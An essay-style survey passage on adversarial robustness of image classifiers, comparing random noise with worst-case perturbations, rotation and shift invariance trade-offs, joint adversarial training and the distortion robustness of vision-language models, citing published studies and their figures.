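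These are typical figures, and one random direction in twenty needs about half the distance or less. But trying many directions helps little. On CIFAR-10, the best of a million random directions would need a distortion about 11 times as long as the worst-case pattern.

This explains why a method that works for rotations fails here. One kind of training in PRBench draws several noise patterns for each image and concentrates on those with the highest loss, much like worst-of-10 training. The resulting network scored 33.5% under a 20-step gradient search but 0.0% under a stronger attack.

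### Attacks with partial control

An attacker may control only some of the directions in which an image can change. Fawzi and colleagues considered one who can choose any pattern within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. On average, the share of $w$'s squared length that lies within this subspace is $m/d$. The shortest successful pattern is therefore longer than the margin by a factor of about

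$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}$$

When $m=1$ the distortion is random noise, and when $m=d$ it is an unrestricted attack. An attacker confined to a subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a pattern only 10 times as long as the unrestricted minimum. In a large photograph, that pattern may still be too faint to see, so the attacker can remain dangerous.

As a demonstration, they restricted the attack to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", written at many sizes and positions. These patterns covered about one dimension in 228, so the predicted factor was 15. A mixture of the words that was too faint to notice changed the label of a photograph to "pineapple".

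Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested the idea on ResNet-50 with 10,000 ImageNet photographs. When they limited the Euclidean length of the distortion, the attack's success depended on the limit multiplied by $\sqrt{m/d}$, as the formula implies. When they limited the largest change to any pixel value, success depended on the limit multiplied by $m/d$. In that case, an attacker who controls 1% of the pixel values needs a limit 100 times as large to match one who controls them all, because no single value can change by more than the limit.

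### How flat the boundaries are

A neural network's boundary is not flat, so Fawzi and colleagues also worked out how much it may bend. Take the largest ball that touches the boundary at a point without crossing it, find the point where that ball is smallest, and call the inverse of its radius the curvature $\kappa$. The square-root rule holds approximately if

$$\kappa\, r\le 0.2\,\frac{m}{d}$$

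leaving out a factor that is close to 1 for large subspaces. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the ball's radius must be at least 500 times the margin. For a single random direction on CIFAR-10 it must be more than 15,000 times the margin, and the omitted factor makes the condition stricter still.

This curvature is hard to measure in thousands of dimensions, so the researchers checked whether the rule predicted the right distances for four networks, using subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of the dimensions. On average, the measured distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. For VGG-19, a large ImageNet network of the time, it was 1.04 times the prediction in the smallest subspaces. The boundaries also looked nearly flat in two-dimensional slices, except where the regions of three labels met.

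The fit is impressive, but these measurements stop at a predicted factor of 10, so the figures of 55 and 388 for pure noise are extrapolations. Pure noise has to move an image much further to reach a boundary, and the boundary may curve over that distance. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reproduces slices through a single network that look flat in some directions and strongly curved in others. I think flatness is a good approximation for most random directions near a photograph, but not for the whole boundary.

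### Why errors in noise imply a nearby error

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in the opposite direction, asking how close a network's nearest error must be if it sometimes fails in noise.

Suppose again that the boundary is flat, at a distance $D$ from the image, and add Gaussian noise of typical size $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. The noise causes an error when this variable exceeds $D$, so the error rate is $\mu=\Phi(-D/\sigma)$, and

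$$D=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Randomised smoothing uses the same formula for its certified radius. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 0.23 from the photograph. On CIFAR-10, the noise has a length of about $0.1\times\sqrt{3072}$, or 5.5, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer to the photograph than a typical noisy copy is. In three dimensions, the same noise would be only 0.17 long, less than the distance to the boundary.

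Lowering the error rate moves a flat boundary away very slowly. For $\sigma=0.1$, the formula gives:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 |

An attack that may change each value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255 can add a pattern with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. A network could therefore pass a test on a million noisy copies of a photograph and still misclassify a copy with a change much smaller than the attack allows.

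This largely reconciles the two answers. A flat boundary would also produce the zeros in the PRBench table, so they don't prove that noise and attacks are unrelated. Random changes of up to 0.03 per value have a standard deviation of 0.017. If an image fails in 0.9% of copies changed this way, the formula puts its nearest error about 0.04 away, while an attack with the same cap on each value can move the image as far as 1.66.

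### How well the formula fits

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used a gradient search to look for the nearest error. Most results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were close to the flat-boundary line. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed from it most, and its errors were further away than the formula gives. This can happen when the errors under noise lie beyond many separate boundaries, each accounting for a small part of the error rate, or when the search misses the nearest error.

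One photograph of a panda shows the formula's strength and its limits. With noise of $\sigma=0.08$, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle", from which the formula predicts a boundary 0.246 away. An attack aimed at that label succeeded at a distance of 0.189. But an attack free to choose any label reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If that boundary were also flat, 38% of the noisy copies would lie beyond it, so the boundary must bend unless the network labels that many of them "indri".

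The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a stronger result that needs no assumption about the boundary, but it applies to the noisy copies rather than the original photograph. If 1% of the copies at $\sigma=0.1$ are errors, at least half of all the copies lie within 0.23 of an error. Any boundary that isn't flat brings the errors closer. The five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already near this limit, so their tolerance around noisy images could not increase much unless they made fewer errors in noise.

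The inequality gives no such rule for the clean photograph, in either direction. In principle, all the errors could lie about 5.5 away from it, where the noisy copies are. Ford and colleagues found a broadly similar case on MNIST, where adversarial training made a network more tolerant of small patterns without improving its accuracy in noise.

On CIFAR-10, tolerance of random noise and tolerance of chosen distortion improved together. Adversarial training and training on strong Gaussian noise each raised both the noise level that the network tolerated and the distance from an image to the nearest error. Noise training had more effect on the tolerated noise level, and adversarial training had more effect on the distance. The link was weaker for other corruptions. Both methods reduced accuracy in fog and at low contrast, and adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% under the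 most severe contrast change.

Testing with noise takes minutes and can still expose a false defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that later attacks had broken, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Passing this test is only weak evidence that a defence works, as the network trained on noise in PRBench shows, but a defence against small added patterns deserves suspicion if it doesn't improve accuracy in noise.

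### Whether they are the same errors

Noise and attacks may exploit different weaknesses, even though the same distance formula applies to both. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, examined this on an artificial visual task for which they knew the true boundary between the classes. With nearly unlimited training data, ordinary test errors lay close to that boundary, on images that people would also find difficult, but adversarial errors lay almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes.

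That favours the view that the problems are separate, but two further results complicate it. Restricting the attack to images that the task itself might produce eliminated 90% of the adversarial errors. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect, so it removed a weakness that attacks had exploited, and the errors that remained were again close to the true boundary. The ordinary errors in this study also came from clean images, whereas Ford and colleagues' argument is about errors on noisy images.

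*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers more evidence for separate causes. As its experiments forced the information inside vision transformers through narrower and narrower layers, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, in step with clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack stayed low throughout. The comparison would be more convincing if accuracy under attack had started high, because a score already near the bottom has little room to fall.

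Nor does the square-root rule explain why the margin is so short in the first place. It gives only the ratio between two distances, and both could be large. Some theorists have argued that short margins are unavoidable in high dimensions. One such result, by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, says that if a class covers less than half of the space of possible images, the chance that one of its images is misclassified or has an error within a distance $\varepsilon$ is at least

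$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

where $U$ is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the space. If $U$ is moderate, the chance is close to 1 even for modest distances.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the assumption behind such results by shrinking the same photographs to a range of sizes. The space each class occupied decreased exponentially as resolution rose. $U$ must then grow exponentially, and the formula can give a value below zero, which is uninformative. Errors still became easier to find at higher resolution, both in ordinary networks and in those trained to resist attacks. Forcing a particular wrong label took only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and the difference narrowed as resolution rose.

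High dimension therefore seems to matter, but for a different reason from the one in the theorem. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examines another possible cause, the number of dimensions that a network's categories occupy.

### Rotations and shifts

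Only three numbers define a rotation combined with a shift: an angle and two distances. If the square-root rule applied, a random change would need to be only $\sqrt3$, or about 1.7, times as large as the worst one. That factor is far too small to explain why a CIFAR-10 network with 61% accuracy on random changes scored below 3% on the grid.

One might suppose that failures simply accumulate as the attacker tries more settings. If each setting failed independently of the others, accuracy at the worst of ten random draws would be the random accuracy raised to the tenth power. For the standard CIFAR-10 network that is $0.6093^{10}$, or 0.7%. The measurements by Engstrom and colleagues are very different:

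| Network | Random accuracy | Worst of ten, if independent | Worst of ten, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 60.9% | 0.7% | 20.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on random rotations and shifts | 90.9% | 38.6% | 79.9% |
| ImageNet, standard | 63.4% | 1.0% | 47.8% |
| ImageNet, trained on random rotations and shifts | 68.6% | 2.3% | 50.6% |

The failures evidently cluster on certain images. If the network labelled each image either always correctly or always wrongly, the clustering would be complete, and ten draws would do no more damage than one. The standard CIFAR-10 network is about a third of the way from independent failures to complete clustering, and the standard ImageNet network is about three quarters of the way. The ImageNet failures cluster partly because the network mislabels 24% of the photographs even without distortion.

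Ten random draws usually expose an image that fails at many settings. An image that fails at 20% of settings has only an 11% chance of surviving all ten, but one that fails at 1% has a 90% chance. On CIFAR-10, ten draws miss failures that the full grid finds in about 17% of the test images. Testing a few evenly spaced angles can also miss failures, because the failing angles are scattered.

When a distortion has only a few parameters, training on random distortion can carry over to the worst case, because the random draws come close to every possible setting. On MNIST, this training raised accuracy on the full grid from 26.0% to 95.8%. It also helped a lot on CIFAR-10 but made almost no difference on ImageNet, so having few parameters does not guarantee that a network will learn to handle the worst case, even though it makes that case easy to search for.

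### Patterns that survive random changes

A random change to the picture often spoils a harmful pattern that the attacker prepared for one fixed view, as might be expected if such patterns occupy rare directions. But Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) showed in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* that an attacker who anticipates changes of viewpoint and lighting can make patterns that survive most of them, even on physical objects photographed from many angles.

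Turning the camera or slightly rotating each incoming image therefore does not reliably remove an attack. It can make the attack harder, because a pattern generally has to be stronger to survive a wider range of changes. Anyone who relies on random changes as a defence should test that defence against an attacker who knows about them.

### What would settle the question

For added noise, evidence is missing on very rare failures. An experiment would need to estimate error rates as low as one in a billion for individual photographs, using statistical methods that don't rely on waiting for failures to occur. It would then compare the distances implied by the formula with those found by strong attacks. The original measurements used networks from 2019 or earlier, so the comparison should include current ones. A close match would show that noise tests can predict tolerance of attacks. If training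 could change one measure without changing the other, as on MNIST, the two would need to be assessed separately.

Finding a network's failures under rotations and shifts requires no theory, because testing a fine grid of them usually finds the failures, and a certificate can rule out any between the grid points. It is still unclear why training on random distortions works so well on digits and so poorly on ImageNet photographs. Training the same network on ImageNet subsets with fewer categories or lower resolution would help to separate the possible causes.

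Smooth bending lies between these cases, because only some of the many numbers in a smooth displacement field can vary freely. Repeating Fawzi and colleagues' subspace test with random families of smooth fields would show whether the square-root rule holds for smooth bending.

Weather and blur need different tests. The strength of a blur is a single number, so an engineer can test the whole range. Snow varies in strength too, but the positions of the flakes add thousands more numbers, and a network that tolerates random snowfall might still fail when someone chooses where the flakes go. Testing the network on random positions and on positions found by searching for errors, at the same density, would show how much worse it performs on the chosen ones.

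## Does tolerance of one distortion weaken tolerance of another?

A system in use may meet tilted, blurred and deliberately altered images, but tolerance of one distortion does not guarantee tolerance of the others. Engstrom and colleagues' network, trained against pixel-bounded perturbations, classified only 6.0% of images correctly at the worst rotation and shift. Some researchers also argue that gaining one kind of tolerance can reduce another.

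### A white dot and a black dot

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) argues for the claim in its title with two pictures. Both are plain grey (value 0) except for one pixel, which is white (+1) in one picture and black (−1) in the other. The pictures are 2 apart, so a linear classifier can put its boundary halfway between them, with a margin of 1. To reach that boundary, an attacker has to turn the pixel grey, leaving the whole picture plain grey.

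Now suppose the classifier must give the same label wherever the dot is. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. A white dot at position $i$ scores $w_i$ and a black one scores $-w_i$, so with the boundary at zero every weight has to be positive. The margin is then

$$\frac{\min_i w_i}{\|w\|_2}\ \le\ \frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

for an image with $d$ pixels, and it reaches this limit only if all the weights are equal. The best such classifier therefore just adds up the pixels. With 1,024 pixels its margin is 1/32, or 0.03. Darkening every pixel by about 0.001 brings the sum to zero, and the picture still looks like a white dot on grey.

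Neural networks are not linear, but Singla and colleagues proved that a two-layer convolutional network with average pooling, no bias terms and infinitely many filters learns this same boundary from the two pictures. Real convolutional networks behaved similarly, and a change of size about $1/\sqrt d$ was enough to cause an error. Fully connected networks, which have a separate weight for every pixel, needed a change of size about 1.

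Shift invariance alone does not reduce the margin this much. Another exactly shift-invariant rule adds the brightest pixel value to the darkest and labels the picture "white" if the total is positive. The smallest change that defeats this rule dims the dot to 0.5 and darkens another pixel to −0.5, which has length 0.71 whatever the size of the picture. No shift-invariant classifier can have a larger margin on both pictures, because 0.71 is half the distance between a white dot and a black dot in different places, which is 1.41. Invariance therefore accounts for the fall from 1 to 0.71, and relying on the sum of the pixels accounts for the rest.

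### Shift invariance in real networks

Singla and colleagues then looked for the effect on real images. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), fully connected networks were about as accurate as shift-invariant ones on clean images and more accurate under attack.

That comparison changes the network's whole design, so another of their MNIST experiments is more informative. They took a network with one layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the image, and varied only how far the filters could slide past the edge. The network's label stayed the same under 18% of random shifts with no sliding and 98% with full sliding. The more shift-invariant versions were less tolerant of attack.

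The evidence from larger photographs is harder to interpret. AlexNet changed its prediction more often than later convolutional networks when an image was shifted, but its accuracy fell more slowly as the attack grew stronger. Vision transformers showed the same pattern compared with ResNets. However, these networks differ in many other ways, and AlexNet started from a lower accuracy.

Shift invariance can also make a network harder to attack. In one artificial task, the classes consisted of waves with odd or even numbers of cycles. With 50 patterns per class, the smallest change that caused an error averaged 0.27 for the shift-invariant network and 0.13 for the fully connected one. When the classes consisted of random patterns, the shift-invariant network was easier to fool, at 0.03 against 0.11. A shifted wave is a mixture of a sine and a cosine with the same number of cycles, so shifting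 adds nothing new to its class. The shifted copies of a random pattern spread in every direction, which leaves less room between the classes.

In *Can We Have It All?*, Sandesh Kamath and colleagues report a related conflict for rotation. According to a summary by Singla and colleagues, training on rotated images made both ordinary and group-equivariant networks more invariant to rotation but less tolerant of pixel attacks. This result is experimental, so another training method might avoid the loss of tolerance to pixel attacks.

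### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, offer an explanation for such conflicts. They use a simple data model in which each image has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, one strong feature $x_0$ and many weak features $x_1$ to $x_d$:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_i\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

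With 10,000 weak features and $\alpha=3$, $\eta$ is 0.03, and a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. But their sum averages 300 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who may change each feature by 0.06 can shift that average to 300 in the wrong direction, and the sum is then almost always wrong. The same attack reduces the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94. A classifier that has to resist pixel attacks should therefore rely on the strong feature.

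Suppose, however, that the features lie on a grid and the attacker can shift the picture by up to three pixels each way. The strong feature could now be in any of 49 places, and a value near 1 does not stand out among weak features that vary by about 1. A classifier can handle the shifts by ignoring those places and adding up the remaining weak features, but then it fails under the pixel attack.

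Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can escape this dilemma. If the attacker can move the strong feature to $N$ places, the average of the error rates under the two attacks is at least

$$\frac12-O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

where the second term shrinks as $N$ grows. (For this proof the strong feature also varies a little around $y$.) Always giving the same answer has an error rate of one half, so for large $N$ no classifier does much better than that.

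The theorem covers every possible classifier, but only for data of this artificial kind. Rearranging the weak features makes no difference in the model, whereas their arrangement in a photograph carries information that a network might use to find a strong feature that has moved.

### Training against both attacks

To see whether real images behave the same way, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against two attacks, using whichever did more damage to each image. One attack changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10. The other was Engstrom and colleagues' grid search over rotations and shifts. An image counts in the "both" columns only if the network classifies it correctly under each attack separately.

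| Training | MNIST: pixel attack | MNIST: rotation and shift | MNIST: both | CIFAR-10: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pixel attack | 91.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 8.7% |
| Rotation and shift | 0.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Worse of the two | 89.6% | 85.6% | 83.8% | 65.7% |

Training for one attack gives almost no protection against the other. Joint training protects against both, with a moderate loss of accuracy. If the two kinds of tolerance did not conflict, a single network could have matched both specialised ones and scored up to 91.4% on MNIST and 71.0% on CIFAR-10. Joint training fell short of these scores by 7.6 and 5.3 points.

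The jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images. This suggests that one network can meet both demands on images it has seen, and that the difficulty is in doing so on new ones.

Joint training also leaves models vulnerable to attacks that combine the two methods. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a rotation and shift with a pixel pattern, each below its maximum allowed strength, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10.

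Some apparent conflicts between tolerances come from the training method. On MNIST, networks trained together against attacks under three kinds of limit on pixel changes kept only about half their accuracy, although networks trained separately against each kind resisted it well. The jointly trained networks had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, so small changes to them had no effect, but a larger change to a few pixels could still cause an error. The gradient is zero below the threshold, so the gradient attacks used in training failed to find those errors, and the networks never learned to correct them.

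### Too much tolerance

A network can also give the same label after the object in a picture has changed. Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues described this failure in 2019, looking for pictures that people would label differently but that produce the same features inside a network. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for small changes that alter the label people would give but not the network's final label. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but networks trained to resist such changes still label it a 3.

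For each of 100 MNIST digits, the researchers' program found the most similar digit from another class, allowing for slight rotations and shifts, and altered the original to look more like it. One researcher also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an edit counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by at most 0.3, 21% of the automatic edits and 26% of the manual ones succeeded. With a limit of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

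They tested the edits on a certified network. Huan Zhang and colleagues had proved that it keeps the correct label on at least 87% of MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The network kept the original label on 96% of the automatically edited digits, but agreed with human labels on only 63% of them, and on 12% of the digits edited by hand. The proof is correct, but the changes it allows include some that turn one digit into another.

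This conflict follows from the definitions. Suppose the nearest picture that people would label differently is a distance $\varepsilon^*$ away. A classifier that keeps its label over any larger distance must mislabel that picture. Lowering the limit to $\varepsilon^*$ removes this error, but the guarantee then omits some larger, harmless changes.

No single limit on the size of a change works for photographs either. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. The change had a Euclidean length of 19, and random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A classifier should respond to the pineapple and ignore the noise.

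On MNIST, adversarial training made networks more likely to miss edits that changed which digit people saw. When an automatic edit of up to 0.3 per pixel changed people's answer, an undefended network agreed with the new answer 33% of the time, while a network trained against changes of that size never did. Only about 20 edited digits changed people's answer, but the other defended networks also agreed with people less often than the undefended one.

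Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the fault, because MNIST digits are centred and cleanly drawn. The number of bright pixels, for example, helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and survives large changes to pixel values, but it has little to do with what makes a shape an 8. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits as well as pixel attacks brought the networks' answers closer to people's. Here, adding one kind of tolerance reduced an excess of another, although the networks still did worse than an undefended network.

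These experiments used much larger limits than the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. But some CIFAR-10 defences are designed to withstand changes of up to 32/255, and Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can mislead people.

### When rotation tolerance need not cost accuracy

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, proved that accuracy on undistorted images need not conflict with accuracy under the worst rotation or shift. They group images into families, each containing slightly rotated and shifted versions of one picture. If every member of a family has the same correct label, the best answer for one member is also the best for the others. A classifier that gives that answer for the whole family is as accurate as possible on ordinary images, and rotating or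 shifting an image within its family cannot reduce that accuracy.

The proof needs three conditions:

- Every image belongs to exactly one family.
- The network is flexible enough to represent any invariant function.
- Training finds the best function for the whole population of images, which in practice would take unlimited data.

Pixel-bounded perturbations do not meet the condition on families, because the sets of allowed changes around different images overlap, and a chain of small changes can lead from a cat to a dog. Rotations would also fail the condition if the data contained digits at every angle, because a chain of 30-degree turns connects a 6 to a 9. The theorem does not cover pixel attacks, so it is compatible with Tramèr and Boneh's result.

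Yang and colleagues added a training penalty on differences between a network's outputs for an image and for its worst rotated or shifted copy. On CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 training gave 71.2% accuracy on the grid of 775 settings, and adding a penalty based on KL divergence raised this to 77.5%, cutting errors by 22%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the penalty raised accuracy from 90.4% to 92.7%, cutting errors by 24%. They chose the penalty's weight by its results on the test images, so the reported gains may be slightly too high.

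On undistorted SVHN images, the penalised network scored 96.1%, compared with 95.5% for standard training. On CIFAR-10, it scored 90.4%, compared with 92.1%. The house numbers in SVHN appear at various tilts, so learning to ignore tilt helps even in the ordinary test. The small loss on CIFAR-10 does not contradict the theorem, because the training set is finite.

On SVHN, training with random rotations and shifts alone lowered clean accuracy to 94.0%, but adding a penalty on squared differences raised it to 96.3%. The drop in accuracy therefore came from how the network learned from the rotated images and was not necessary for tolerating rotation.

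### The price of pixel tolerance

Tolerance of pixel attacks has reduced accuracy on undistorted images much more. In VanillaBench, released in July 2026, Bunzel compared 186 networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks on undistorted images. The last two columns show how many percentage points less accurate the tolerant networks were on average.

| Test | Clean accuracy of tolerant networks | Behind the best ordinary network | Behind an ordinary network of similar design |
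|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest change 8/255 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, largest change 8/255 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, largest change 4/255 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because the best ordinary networks often have newer designs. It is still approximate, because for about half of the tolerant networks Bunzel found no published result for an ordinary network of exactly the same design and used a related one. Counting only exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 gap to 14.0 points. Some tolerant networks also learned from extra images, which can make the gap look smaller.

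The averages include networks from as early as 2018. The ten CIFAR-10 networks that best tolerate attacks within the 8/255 limit average 93.7% accuracy on clean images, about six percentage points below the best ordinary network.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues devised the data model that Tramèr and Boneh adapted, and proved that such a cost is unavoidable in that model. A classifier that resists pixel attacks has to rely on the strong feature, which is right with probability $p_0$. If $p_0$ is 95%, the classifier gives up the 99.9% accuracy it could get by combining the weak features. For photographs, the cost has only been observed in the networks built so far.

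### Does equivariance help against pixel attacks?

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict Kamath and colleagues. It reports that layers equivariant to rotation and scale made networks more tolerant of pixel attacks, without adversarial training. The networks had 4 or 10 layers, and the images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10C, a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

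The strongest result came from a 10-layer network in which every convolutional layer was equivariant to quarter turns. It labelled 52.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a projected gradient descent attack that could change each pixel value by up to 0.03, about 8/255. An adversarially trained ordinary network scored 54.0%.

The 52.4% is surprisingly high for a network that never trained on attacks, but Wang and colleagues used only projected gradient descent and a weaker, single-step gradient attack. Until someone runs AutoAttack on these networks, the figure is best treated as a loose upper bound.

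The accompanying theory does not explain such a large gain. It shows that in a rotation-equivariant network, the top label's lead over the other labels is equally sensitive to pixel changes at every rotation of an image, but that sensitivity can still be high.

Wang and colleagues attacked the corrupted images in CIFAR-10C with a limit of 0.01 and averaged the accuracy over 19 corruptions. An ordinary network scored 7.3%, and adding a rotation-equivariant branch raised this to 13.6%. Adding a scale-equivariant branch as well lowered it to 3.0%, although the network with both branches had been the most tolerant of the five main designs on uncorrupted images.

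### Training for several distortions together

If two kinds of tolerance compete, the designer can still look for a better compromise. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, bend each training image and add a pixel pattern to it:

$$x' = x^{\tau}+\delta$$

The attack adjusts the displacement field $\tau$ to increase the network's error, then adjusts $\delta$ on the newly bent image, and repeats. To keep the bending hard to see, the longest arrow in the field is limited to about 0.3 of a pixel for CIFAR-10. Zhang and Wang found that the combined attack was stronger than either part alone, and that training on it improved tolerance of both. This training prepares a network for mixed attacks, which Tramèr and Boneh's joint training did not include.

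A vision system may be able to tolerate both bending and pixel changes more easily than both rotation and pixel changes. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (Sun, Li and Lin, 2021) found that stronger training against pixel attacks increased tolerance of local bending but reduced tolerance of changes that move the whole picture, such as rotation. This held on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a collection of larger photographs.

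To balance the competing aims, they also proposed a training loss that is a weighted sum of four losses, one for clean images and one for each of three attacks. The program recalculates the weights at every step to keep any one loss from dominating. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, each averaged over several attack strengths.

| Training | Pixel attack | Local bending | Whole-image movement |
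|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.8% | 9.3% | 57.3% |
| Pixel attack only | 70.2% | 72.3% | 18.9% |
| All attacks, equal weights | 49.7% | 79.9% | 65.0% |
| All attacks, adjusted weights | 51.7% | 80.4% | 66.4% |

Adjusting the weights adds less than two points in each column, but it matters more when the pixel attack used in training is very strong. With an attack limit of 16/255, equal weights reduced clean accuracy to 56.4%, while one setting of the adjustable method kept it at 82.6%. The network trained with that setting was less tolerant of pixel attacks (53.7% compared with 64.1%) but more tolerant of whole-image movement (66.6% compared with 51.4%).

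### Why the studies disagree

The proofs of conflict cover narrow cases. Singla and colleagues' proof applies to linear classifiers and one kind of infinitely wide network, and Tramèr and Boneh's applies to artificial data. The argument about excessive tolerance applies to any images, but only when the allowed change is large enough to turn one picture into another that people would label differently. For networks trained on photographs, only experiments show that rotation tolerance conflicts with pixel tolerance.

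Some of the evidence for a trade-off depends on how the attack searches for failures. In Sun and colleagues' table, training against pixel attacks lowers tolerance of whole-image movement from 57.3% to 18.9%. They searched for harmful movements by following the gradient, which misses many failures under rotation. Tramèr and Boneh searched a full grid of rotations and shifts, and found that a standard CIFAR-10 network scored 5.9% and one trained on pixel attacks about 9%. The two attacks allowed different ranges of movement, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the standard network may have had little tolerance of rotation to lose.

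In the rotation studies, Kamath and colleagues trained networks to give an image the same label at more angles, whereas Wang and colleagues made the layers equivariant, which does not by itself make the final label invariant. Equivariant layers could therefore help against pixel attacks even if training for invariance weakens resistance to them.

Singla and colleagues' experiment with sliding filters suggests how to separate these effects. Researchers could run a similar experiment on rotation by taking one network design, varying only how invariant its output is to rotation, and testing every version with AutoAttack and a fine grid of rotations. If tolerance of pixel changes fell steadily as invariance rose, the conflict would be much harder to attribute to differences in design or to weak attacks.

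## Do larger models and more data remove the weakness?

Most of the networks that showed these conflicts were small, and many were trained on only tens of thousands of images. Much larger networks trained on billions of images have since done well on vision problems that once seemed to need special methods, so they might also learn to tolerate distortion. Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks partly support this idea, because they handled their training images and had trouble only with new ones, and more data usually narrows that gap.

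Larger models and more data may instead raise average accuracy without removing the worst cases. Harmful distortions that rarely occur by chance are also rare in training data, even in very large datasets. For added noise, the flat-boundary formula supports this, because even a tenfold cut in the error rate moves the nearest error only slightly further from the original image.

### Ordinary distortion in open models

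*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 publicly downloadable vision-language models with 4 to 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). It used 42 distortions at three strengths each, plus seven simple changes such as turning the picture upside down, for a total of 133 settings. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMBench, where the answers depend mostly on the picture, and MMMU-Pro, where general knowledge helps more.

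The main comparison covers nine of the models and leaves out two versions that reason at length before answering. On MMBench, between 64% and 91% of mild distortions, depending on the model, lowered the score by at most one percentage point.

The losses did not match how bad a picture looks to a person. Strongly reducing brightness lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, but mild glass blur, which imitates the view through frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from elastic bending and upsampling, which creates extra pixels by interpolation. On average, the models scored 46.7 points higher with the picture than without it, and strong upsampling removed about two thirds of that advantage.

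Saxena and colleagues suspect that the cause is dividing images into patches, because bending and resampling disturb the content of each patch. Their experiments don't test this explanation, and it doesn't obviously account for glass blur, which did more harm at its mildest setting than at its strongest.

Turning the picture upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points, and inverting its colours lowered it by 10.1. These figures may overstate the weakness, because the expected answers stayed the same. If a question asks about the colour of a car, inverting the colours can change the correct answer, in which case it is not a distortion.

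The table gives the MMBench results. A loss is severe if it exceeds a tenth of the model's accuracy on undistorted images. The last column compares each model's errors on distorted images with those of Gemma 3.

| Model | Parameters | Undistorted accuracy | Largest loss, in points | Settings with severe loss | Errors relative to Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 4 billion | 88.4% | 26.3 | 3.8% | 77.5% |
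| Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | 90.2% | 30.2 | 5.3% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 30 billion | 90.7% | 29.4 | 3.8% | 62.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | 4 billion | 86.3% | 30.5 | 9.8% | 98.3% |
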